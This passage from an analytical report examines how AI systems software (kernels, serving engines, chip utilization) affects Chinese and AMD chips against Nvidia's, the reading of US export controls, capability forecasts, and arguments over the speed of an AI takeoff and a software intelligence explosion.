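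Published successes give an incomplete picture, because companies seldom write papers about failed runs. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable chips, slow links between them, and weaker software, so it's unclear how much difference better software alone would have made. Ten months later, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

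### AMD and Nvidia

*AgentX*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), compared AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200 by replaying 393 recorded sessions of a coding agent, some with up to a million tokens of context. The MI355X has about as much arithmetic capacity as the B200 and 1.5 times as much memory, so software accounts for much of the difference in their results.

On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, how AMD's MI355X compared with Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar depended on the date and the serving engine. Until August 21, the MI355X running SGLang matched the B200 running vLLM. Then Nvidia and the company Inferact improved vLLM, and the B200 moved ahead. When both chips ran SGLang, the B200 had been ahead all along.

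AMD's own engine, ATOM, beat vLLM on the same MI355X and responded faster than a B200 running vLLM. But Quilici and colleagues report that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features. Few customers can benefit from its speed until AMD's engineers move the improvements into vLLM and SGLang.

Differences in software can outweigh any plausible difference in chip price. For GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's when both used SGLang and each user received 150 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis calculates that tokens would cost less on Nvidia's chips even if AMD gave its chips away, because power and hosting still cost money. But when AMD's chips ran ATOM, they beat Nvidia's GB300 racks over part of the range of speeds on a measure that includes the wait for the first token, so the hardware could compete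 at least at those speeds.

Such gaps can also shrink quickly. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that AMD's throughput on a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled in less than two months. Nvidia's older H200 didn't improve in four months on one setup, because its software was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. AMD still performed poorly when combining three techniques that each worked reasonably well alone: separating prefill from decode, spreading experts over many chips and using 4-bit numbers.

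### An older chip without 4-bit arithmetic

In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, Huang (2026) got a smaller V4 model running on AMD's MI250, which has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point numbers. An early version produced about 60 tokens per second, but its output was wrong because one kernel returned zeros and another read blocks of weights in the wrong order. After these faults were fixed, it produced only about 15 tokens per second.

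Huang then wrote kernels that unpack the 4-bit weights and multiply them as 8-bit integers, which the chip does support. The largest single gain came from a faster way for the chips to add up their partial results, which raised the speed from about 26 to 60 tokens per second. By August, the speed had reached about 75 on the same hardware. Huang warns that these measurements come from different software versions, not one controlled series. In the final tests, two of 16 long requests still produced a different first token when repeated, so correct output on short test questions doesn't guarantee identical behavior elsewhere.

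This work made an old chip useful for a new model, but the chip still could not replace a new one. With four MI250s, which contain eight processors in total, the system produced 1,327 tokens per second for 64 users at once.

### What software can't supply

Utilization has a ceiling, so software can't close a large gap in chip speed. If Huawei had raised utilization on Pangu Ultra MoE from 30% to 85%, each chip would have processed about 690 tokens per second, still less than half the rate of an H800 in DeepSeek's run.

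Bandwidth sets a similar limit when a model generates text. Zhao and colleagues calculate it for DeepSeek-V3 with one expert per chip and 32 tokens per chip at a time. Sending each token to nine experts and back moves about 6 megabytes, which takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. With two micro-batches taking turns and 61 layers, the minimum time per token is

2 × 121 µs × 61 = 14.8 ms

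However the work is scheduled, that network limits each user to about 67 passes per second. Links of 900 gigabytes per second would raise this theoretical limit 18-fold, to about 1,200. Software can get more from each pass by predicting an extra token, but that made DeepSeek's generation only 1.8 times as fast.

Software also has a hard time making up for missing memory. In the AgentX tests, a B300 system could hold the keys and values of 43 million tokens, while a B200 system could hold 22 million. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all of the extra memory is available for keys and values. The B300 system found 91% of the data it needed in fast memory while running 384 sessions. The B200 system found 73% while running about half as many, and had to fetch most of the rest from the server's ordinary memory. On the H200, which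 has even less memory, relying on such transfers made delays unreasonable as the number of users grew.

A company can compensate for slower chips by using more of them, if it can get enough. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). But The News International's *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (2026) reports that the timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

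The software also takes scarce engineers months to write. Patel and colleagues report that most of the AMD engineers who could make the company's serving techniques work together were in China, and that the work would have to wait until after Chinese New Year. Engineers may have to redo much of this work for a new model. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, AMD's chips handled short conversations on the first day, but vLLM was unusable on them for long conversations during the first week.

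### Did DeepSeek show that export controls failed?

One reading of DeepSeek-V3 is that the export controls failed. US rules had kept the H100 out of China, yet DeepSeek used only 2,048 chips with slower links between them to train a model that it rated as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its engineers worked around the slower links, the main restriction, so well that the chips ran at nearly the speed of Meta's unrestricted ones. On this view, DeepSeek turned to efficient methods because chips were scarce, and the controls may even have helped create a stronger competitor.

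The other reading is that the controls raised DeepSeek's costs and limited its scale. Zhao and colleagues write that the company's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. At the same utilization, 16,384 chips would have done eight times as much training in the same two months, about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or two-thirds of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek also used part of each chip to forward traffic and spent engineering time on a problem its American competitors didn't have. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

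Amodei defends the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argues that efficiency gains lead companies to train better models rather than spend less, so a developer with more chips gains more from the same methods. He also cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. If so, the 2,048 chips used for the V3 run were a small part of the company's total resources. Amodei runs an American competitor of DeepSeek, so his company benefits from the controls.

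The choice between the two readings depends partly on what the controls were meant to do. They failed if the goal was to keep Chinese companies from building a model at the level of late 2024, but V3 is weak evidence of failure if the goal was to limit how much computing those companies could do, because the H800 kept the H100's full speed in the formats used for training. The United States had also banned sales of the H800 by the end of 2023, and a model trained on chips bought before then can't show how well the stricter rule works. Most of V3's saving also came from a published model design that companies with unrestricted chips could copy.

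Training a leading model entirely on Chinese chips would be a harder test of what software can overcome. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reports such a plan, citing a Chinese newspaper's industry sources, and *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gives 2027 as the target. Even a successful run would not show how much further DeepSeek could have got with the same engineers and as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

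## Do capability forecasts leave systems software out?

The main forecasting models have no separate variable for systems software. Their builders either hold utilization constant or let gains from better systems software appear as cheaper hardware or faster algorithmic progress. For pre-training, leaving out this variable changes a forecast by only a few months. It matters more for reinforcement learning and serving, where a chip's peak FLOP/s is a poor predictor of its actual output.

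### Where systems software enters each model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast of when someone could afford to train a transformative AI model, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute this would take from comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks the other half of her model into three terms:

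affordable compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic progress

Utilization is part of the first term. Cotra assumed that chips would run at about a third of their peak speed. She also sketched how FLOP per dollar could rise 144-fold in about 20 years. A factor of 6 would come from chips designed for deep learning, with low-precision arithmetic and better links. Developers need new kernels and communication software to use these chips fully, so Cotra's model counts some systems progress as hardware progress and treats the rest as constant.

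In Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025), progress depends on investment. Spending on hardware research increases FLOP per dollar, and spending on software research reduces the FLOP needed for a given capability. A faster kernel doesn't reduce the FLOP needed, so it doesn't fit the software term, and neither model has an equation for utilization. Davidson's model does link compute to research speed, because its software research requires chips for experiments.

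The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a compute forecast with its *AI 2027* scenario. In it, the leading company's largest training run grows about fivefold a year, from 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2025 to 2 × 10²⁸ in May 2027, partly because the later run lasts twice as long. The forecast counts chips in H100-equivalents, which rate each chip by its hardware, so running better software on the same chips doesn't change the count.

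The group's current AI Futures Model multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. It then estimates how much effective compute is needed for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecasters originally based this estimate on METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. In the model, research speed depends on coding labor, compute for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. A scheduler that fitted more experiments onto the same chips would act like extra compute, but the model has no input for it.

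Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a simpler model. The time horizon depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. With *E* for the compute spent on experiments,

yearly increase in *A* ∝ *A*¹⁻ᵇ × *E*ᵃ

The exponent *b* allows for ideas getting harder to find, and *a* sets how much more progress extra experiments bring. The researchers account for utilization only when they convert OpenAI's spending into FLOP, a step they say involves guesswork. For later years, they assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

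| Model | Utilization | Where better systems software would appear | What sets research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Constant, about one third | Partly in hardware prices | Nothing; algorithms improve along a fixed curve |
| Davidson, 2023 | No separate term | FLOP per dollar, if anywhere | Labor and experiment compute |
| GATE, 2025 | No separate term | FLOP per dollar, if anywhere | Research investment |
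| *AI 2027* compute forecast | Not part of the chip count | Nowhere in the chip count | Chips set aside for experiments |
| AI Futures Model, 2026 | No separate term | Software efficiency, if anywhere | Coding labor, experiment compute, research taste |
| Whitfill and colleagues | A guess within FLOP per dollar | FLOP per dollar, on its past trend | Experiment compute |

None of these models includes a decline in productivity per chip as clusters grow. They assume that engineers will keep solving the failure and network traffic problems that come with larger clusters.

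### How much the omission changes a pre-training forecast

Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading models grew about 4.2 times a year, and its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a newer figure of 5 times a year for leading language models since 2020. A developer that raised utilization from 40% to 60% over three years would get 1.5 times as much work from its chips, a gain of about 1.14 times a year. Over the same three years, training compute growing 4.2 times a year would increase 74 times.

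A forecast that left out this factor of 1.5 would reach a given amount of compute too late. The delay is

delay in years = ln 1.5 ÷ ln(yearly growth)

| Quantity in the forecast | Yearly growth | Delay from leaving out a factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's hardware prices and algorithms, with constant spending | 1.74× | 8.8 months |
| Training compute, older estimate | 4.2× | 3.4 months |
| Training compute, newer estimate | 5× | 3.0 months |
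| Effective compute, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year | 12.6× | 1.9 months |

The first row assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and that the compute needed for a given result halves just as fast, which is within Cotra's range of two to three years. The omission shifts the date more in a slow forecast because other gains take longer to make up for it. But Cotra's estimates of the compute required vary by a factor of more than ten billion depending on the comparison with biology, so a nine-month shift hardly matters in that forecast.

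Even these delays may be too long, because a forecaster who extrapolates measured training FLOP has already included past gains in utilization. Those gains seem to have added little, however. Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to more chips, longer runs and better chips, and doesn't mention utilization. Its other figures point the same way. Training compute grows about 5 times a year and training costs grow 3.5 times, so compute per dollar grows about 5/3.5 = 1.43 times. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, which is enough to explain that growth. This is only a rough check because the two trends cover different periods, but it is consistent with the slow rise in utilization in published training runs.

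Better utilization also speeds up experiments, and the model by Whitfill and colleagues can be used to estimate how much this adds. When *E* grows steadily, *A* eventually grows in proportion to *E* raised to the power *a*/*b*, and the researchers estimate that *a*/*b* is about 0.95 for OpenAI. Getting 1.5 times as much from the chips used for experiments would therefore raise algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 1.5⁰·⁹⁵ = 1.47. Together with the direct gain in training, this would raise effective compute 2.2-fold.

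That is probably too much, because it assumes that researchers' labor never limits progress. If labor instead has a weight of 67% and experiment compute 33%, the exponent falls to about 0.31 and effective compute rises 1.7-fold. The researchers estimate that the time horizon grows with effective compute to the power 0.454, so the horizon would become 1.27 to 1.43 times as long. If the horizon doubles every seven months, this brings a forecast forward by about two and a half to three and a half months.

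A slowdown in spending would make a much bigger difference. Based on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033. If past trends continued, it would reach that point in 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

### Reinforcement learning and serving

FLOP counts describe pre-training fairly well because the chips do similar work throughout. Reinforcement learning combines training with text generation, which often uses the chips' arithmetic units less efficiently. Suppose a developer has been running all its chips at 40% utilization, then switches half of them to generating text at 10% utilization. Average utilization falls to 25%, and a forecaster who still assumes 40% overestimates the developer's FLOP by a factor of 1.6.

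If new software doubles the speed of generation during reinforcement learning but raises average utilization only from 25% to 30%, total FLOP rises by a fifth while the model gets twice as many attempts to learn from. A forecast based on FLOP would miss most of that improvement. Asynchronous training has made reinforcement learning about 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast as it is with good synchronous software. That gain is at least as large as the gain from raising pre-training utilization from 40% to 60%, and developers achieved it within a few years.

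Serving has changed even faster. According to Quilici and colleagues, long sessions with AI agents now make up most commercial inference traffic. In these sessions, memory and the links between chips often limit speed more than arithmetic does. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, reports that the world's capacity for serving agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew by a factor of 2.6. Agent-serving capacity per FLOP/s therefore grew by a factor of about 1.8.

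Most of that extra factor of 1.8 probably comes from hardware. Li calculated the growth from chip sales and an index of inference performance. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) describes the index as a comparison of hardware that covers memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI built it to capture differences between chips. Newer chips tend to score well because of features that FLOP/s doesn't measure. For example, the B300 has the same 8-bit peak as the B200, but its extra memory let it run about twice as many agent sessions in the AgentX tests.

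Software still affects the result, since new chips reach their potential only with suitable kernels and serving engines. But if the index gives each type of chip a fixed score, the 4.6 leaves out software updates that speed up chips already in use. If such updates made all chips 1.5 times as fast over the year, for example, capacity would have grown 6.9 times. In MLPerf's inference tests, new software raised speeds on the same chips by factors of 1.2 to 2.8 in six months. The supply of 8-bit compute grows 2.6 times a year, or about 1.6 times in six months, so software can matter as much as new chips for serving. But gains of that size come mostly in the first months after a new chip or model appears, so forecasters shouldn't expect them every half-year.

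### The case for tracking achieved compute

Many compute forecasts use peak FLOP/s because chipmakers publish it and it doesn't depend on who uses the chip. Critics want forecasters to instead track how much work the chips do in practice. Two companies can get very different amounts of work from identical chips, and running prefill and decode on separate machines can raise a service's output without changing any chip's peak.

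Peak figures also become harder to compare as chip designs diverge. Groq's inference chips keep the model in on-chip memory and move data at 150 terabytes per second. They have no separate main memory, so their bandwidth would count as zero in a forecast based on main-memory bandwidth.

Lu proposes measuring useful work per unit of energy. A developer's utilization can seem to fall when a chipmaker advertises a higher peak, whereas work per joule changes only if the work or the energy does. This measure would suit forecasters who expect electricity to limit growth. But it would count better software and better chips as the same kind of progress, so separating their effects would still require tests on fixed hardware.

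Achieved compute is harder to measure than peak compute because it depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates serving capacity by assuming that the chips run one model, Kimi K2.6, and the same chips would have a different capacity running another model. Companies also rarely publish how fast their systems run, so outsiders would have to estimate achieved compute from benchmarks that may not resemble actual use.

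A forecaster may not need extra data on systems software. Past trends in training compute, benchmark scores and time horizons already include the effects of better software. If software keeps improving at the same rate, extending the trend gives the right answer even if the forecaster doesn't account for utilization. This is a good reason to leave systems software out of pre-training forecasts, including the work that keeps ever larger clusters running.

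Extending the past trend in training compute stops working when systems progress speeds up, slows down or reaches a ceiling. If utilization rose from 60% by a factor of 1.14 a year, it would reach 80%, close to the practical limit on Nvidia's chips, in about two years. Growth in training compute would then slow from 4.2 times a year to 3.7 times. After five more years, a forecaster who had extended the old trend would expect about twice as much compute as developers had, and would expect them to reach a given amount about six months too early.

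The error would be larger if all systems progress stopped, including the work that prevents utilization from falling as clusters grow. By the rough estimate used earlier, this progress multiplies training compute by about 1.27 a year. Without it, training compute would grow 3.3 times a year instead of 4.2, and after five years the forecast would be a year too early.

Slower growth in hardware would also make software more important. When training compute grows 4.2 times a year, a rise in utilization from 40% to 60% over three years accounts for 9% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If compute grew only 1.5 times a year, the same rise would account for a third.

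AI agents already write kernels that companies use, and they could make systems software improve faster than the trend. But utilization has a limit, and faster research would only reach it sooner. Faster work on algorithms could matter more, because nobody knows of a similar limit on how much capability a FLOP can yield.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project concluded that the overall rate of progress had already changed. Its main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that Anthropic's combined score went from rising about 15 points a year to about 29. METR judged that a change in the growth of training compute could not explain this, but the evidence is in the redacted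 part of its report.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past (roughly 2 to the power 0.8). They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on compute.

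Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the probability of AI speeding up progress this much by November 2026 below 4%. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by November, they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario.

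All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters used several methods:

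| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does, extended | Late 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of their own speedup, extended | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but several depend on the same study. When METR recalculated the acceleration under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were, it got rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one. Applying the same 80% share would put AI's contribution between 1.08 and 2.3. At the low end, progress would hardly have sped up, and the forecasters would have had little reason to change their dates.

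The estimate could soon have practical consequences for Anthropic. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

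Benchmark scores reflect everything Anthropic improved, including its systems software, so METR's study can't show how much came from faster kernels, quicker experiments or better training methods. The study does raise doubts about models in which compute alone sets the pace. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that progress speeds up only when compute grows faster. If METR is right that training compute doesn't explain the change, then either Anthropic got more out of its experiments, or research labor, much of it now done by AI, matters more than Whitfill and colleagues' main model allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. A shortage of compute for experiments could still become a bottleneck, and developers would then depend more on software that runs additional experiments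 on the same chips.

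## What does it imply for the speed of an AI takeoff?

Better systems software could speed up the early part of an AI takeoff, but it can't sustain one for long. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating some human work to automating nearly all of it. In Davidson's compute-centric model, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, the gap to cross is the extra compute needed to train an AI that could automate 100% of the economy rather than 20%. If developers cross that gap faster, everyone else has less time to adapt.

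The fastest takeoff would come from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to build.

### The returns to software research

Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show how these effects compete. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 3 papers and the one after that 4.5, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months,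 and progress accelerates. If the second and third doublings take 6 and 18 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

The parameter *r* summarizes this race. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else limits it, then

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the current one = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

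When *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and when *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer. Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, but it can still be fast for a while when *r* is lower. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. It assumes that a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its supply of chips stays the same. Software progress then becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. For *r*, the range is 0.4 to 3.6 and the median is 1.2, which Forethought reached in steps:

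| Step | *r* |
|---|---|
| Estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger clusters to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are guesses, and the result is close to the dividing line. Forethought puts the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at only about 60%. Chan and colleagues cite higher central estimates of *r*, from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half.

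In the first year, the initial jump matters more than *r*. Forethought assumes that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, which weakens the feedback. At its median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so acceleration builds slowly. The simulation gives a 60% chance that software improvements alone produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance that they produce at least ten. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

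The feedback did not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculated that each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by 15% for the feedback to sustain itself. The paper's rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents appeared was 9%. That estimate relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and the researchers found signs that the figure was rising. METR's study of Anthropic came out a month later, so the 9% doesn't reflect it.

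### Would chips become the bottleneck?

The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. With a fixed number of chips, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists describe such limits with a formula that combines two inputs. If today's compute and labor both equal 1 and have equal weight, then

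speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If it is negative, even unlimited labor can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. For American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4, a value that would cap AI software progress at about 6 times today's speed. At −0.2 the cap is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is 1,024 times.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that researchers need experiments rather than chips themselves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so experiments can increase along with labor. The essay also questions the use of factory data, because those studies typically cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while an intelligence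 explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Forethought considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. In that range, compute would do little to limit progress until AI labor had grown to about 100,000 times what people contribute.

Skeptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, so the compute each one needs grows as fast as the runs do. Forethought points out that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's total supply of compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments. Progress in algorithms did not slow. But researchers had rapidly growing compute throughout that decade, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the growth stopped.

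Existing data don't settle the dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, labor could replace compute, but when the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the same data imply that each is of little use without the other.

In estimating *r*, Forethought gives labor and compute equal weight in research. If labor's weight were one third and Forethought's other median values stayed the same, *r* would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump.

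The two camps' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone raises effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho leans toward the view that compute bottlenecks are strong, but he still gives a gain of that size about a 15% chance.

### A small gain that arrives early

Systems software matters to the dispute over takeoff speed because a faster kernel or a better scheduler lets the same chips run more experiments. If a company also uses those chips to run AI systems that do research, better serving software lets it run more of them.

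Forethought's equations give a rough estimate of how much higher utilization would speed up progress. At the median values, the speed of progress grows with the 0.3 power of the number of AI researchers and the 0.3 power of experiment compute. If utilization rose from 40% to 100% and both inputs increased 2.5-fold, progress would be 2.5⁰·³ × 2.5⁰·³ = 1.7 times as fast. At 80% utilization, which is near the practical limit for Nvidia's chips, the factor is 1.5. This is useful but much smaller than the median eightfold speedup from automating research. It also happens only once and leaves *r* unchanged, so if *r* is below 1, progress still fades, although the company gets further first.

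However, the gain can come early. A company can start using a faster kernel as soon as its engineers trust it, while a better training method usually helps only after a new training run. In a variant of Forethought's model that examines this delay, training time has to halve each time progress doubles in speed, and each halving uses up one doubling of software efficiency. Raising utilization from 40% to 80% would halve training time without using up a doubling, but a company could do this only once.

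The remaining room looks small next to algorithmic progress, whether that runs at 3 times a year or at Ho's guess of 10:

| Change | Gain | Equivalent at 3× a year | Equivalent at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization from 40% to 80% | 2× | 8 months | 4 months |
| Utilization from 40% to 100% | 2.5× | 10 months | 5 months |
| Utilization from 18%, as for Beam, to 80% | 4.4× | 16 months | 8 months |
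| From 40% to 80%, plus a move from 16-bit to mostly 4-bit training | 5.4× | 18 months | 9 months |

The last row is optimistic, because it assumes that 4-bit training doesn't reduce quality and that utilization doesn't fall in the new format. During an intelligence explosion, algorithmic progress would match each of these gains even sooner. If algorithms improved 8 times as fast as they do now, they would match the whole gain from raising utilization from 40% to 100% in three to five weeks.

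Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" because it helps most where tests are easy to run, as they are for inference software. These parts improve quickly and then reach a limit. One of their examples is a kernel at 50% efficiency, which can at most double in speed. A spurt can also end because the parts that AI can't improve increasingly limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law implies.

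### Where more room may remain

Software could still speed up reinforcement learning and AI agents more than pre-training utilization suggests, because both spend much of their chip time decoding. In MLPerf's server test, DeepSeek-R1 reached only 27% of the chips' 16-bit peak after six months of improvement. Serving software probably won't reach 80%, but it can keep raising the number of tokens a chip produces each time it reads the weights. With these gains, an automated research company's AI researchers would write more code and its reinforcement learning runs would finish sooner.

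Redesigning models to suit the chips could bring further gains, and the 100% ceiling on utilization doesn't limit these because they reduce the amount of arithmetic needed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3.1 405B. Developers can get these savings only if they also write new systems software.

Forethought estimates that software as a whole is very far from its limit. It starts from the human brain, which performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations while learning from birth to adulthood. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than a person's. Forethought widens this to a range of 100 to a million times. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning, such as more and better teaching material, and learning rules that the brain's physical structure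 doesn't allow. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

Systems software contributes almost nothing to that distance. Forethought counts training FLOP, so its estimate leaves out gains from better hardware utilization, but full utilization would add only a factor of 2.5, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. The estimate is also weak because it multiplies many guesses. Forethought lowered the upper end because some of them may count the same gain twice. For comparison, the largest historical gain Forethought cites is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Even if the limit is as distant as Forethought thinks, AI researchers might not find a way to reach it.

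Progress could also slow down long before the limit. In Forethought's model, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or about two of the eleven orders of magnitude in the median case.

### What each side can draw from this

People who expect a fast takeoff can argue that better systems software would ease the shortage of experiments just when AI labor becomes plentiful. Forethought lists "optimising every part of the stack" among the things abundant AI labor could do, along with running smaller experiments and stopping them early. AI agents already write kernels that large companies use, so AI could help in this way well before it can do all of the research.

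Automated engineering might matter even more for keeping utilization from falling than for raising it. If AI researchers changed the design of their models every week, each new design would start with untuned software. After DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, engineers spent 26 days speeding it up on AMD's chips. Agents that could do such work in hours would keep untuned software from slowing research, even if utilization never rose above today's level.

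People who expect a slow takeoff can point to the ceiling on utilization and to gains that depend on scale. Ho argues in his Epoch AI review that models of an intelligence explosion attribute progress to researchers when it came from larger training runs. If so, estimates of *r* are too high for a world with a fixed number of chips. Better utilization would help a little, since it is one of the few ways to enlarge a run without buying hardware. If a new design's advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, 2.5 times as much training compute would multiply that advantage by about 1.4 to 1.5.

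But Ho also thinks that many earlier estimates of *r* assumed software progress that was too slow, at 3× a year rather than 10×, and that correcting this makes an explosion more likely. He thinks the net effect is unclear, though he finds an explosion less likely than he did before his review.

The work of adapting software to each new type of chip limits how quickly a company can benefit from new hardware. This is a weaker argument for a slow takeoff than it seems, because a software intelligence explosion, by definition, doesn't need new hardware. Engineers who stay on the same chips can keep improving the same kernels until the model changes.

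### Cheaper models and more capable ones

A faster kernel lets a company run more copies of a model but doesn't make each copy more capable. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the usual model of an intelligence explosion treats enough weak researchers as equal to a strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

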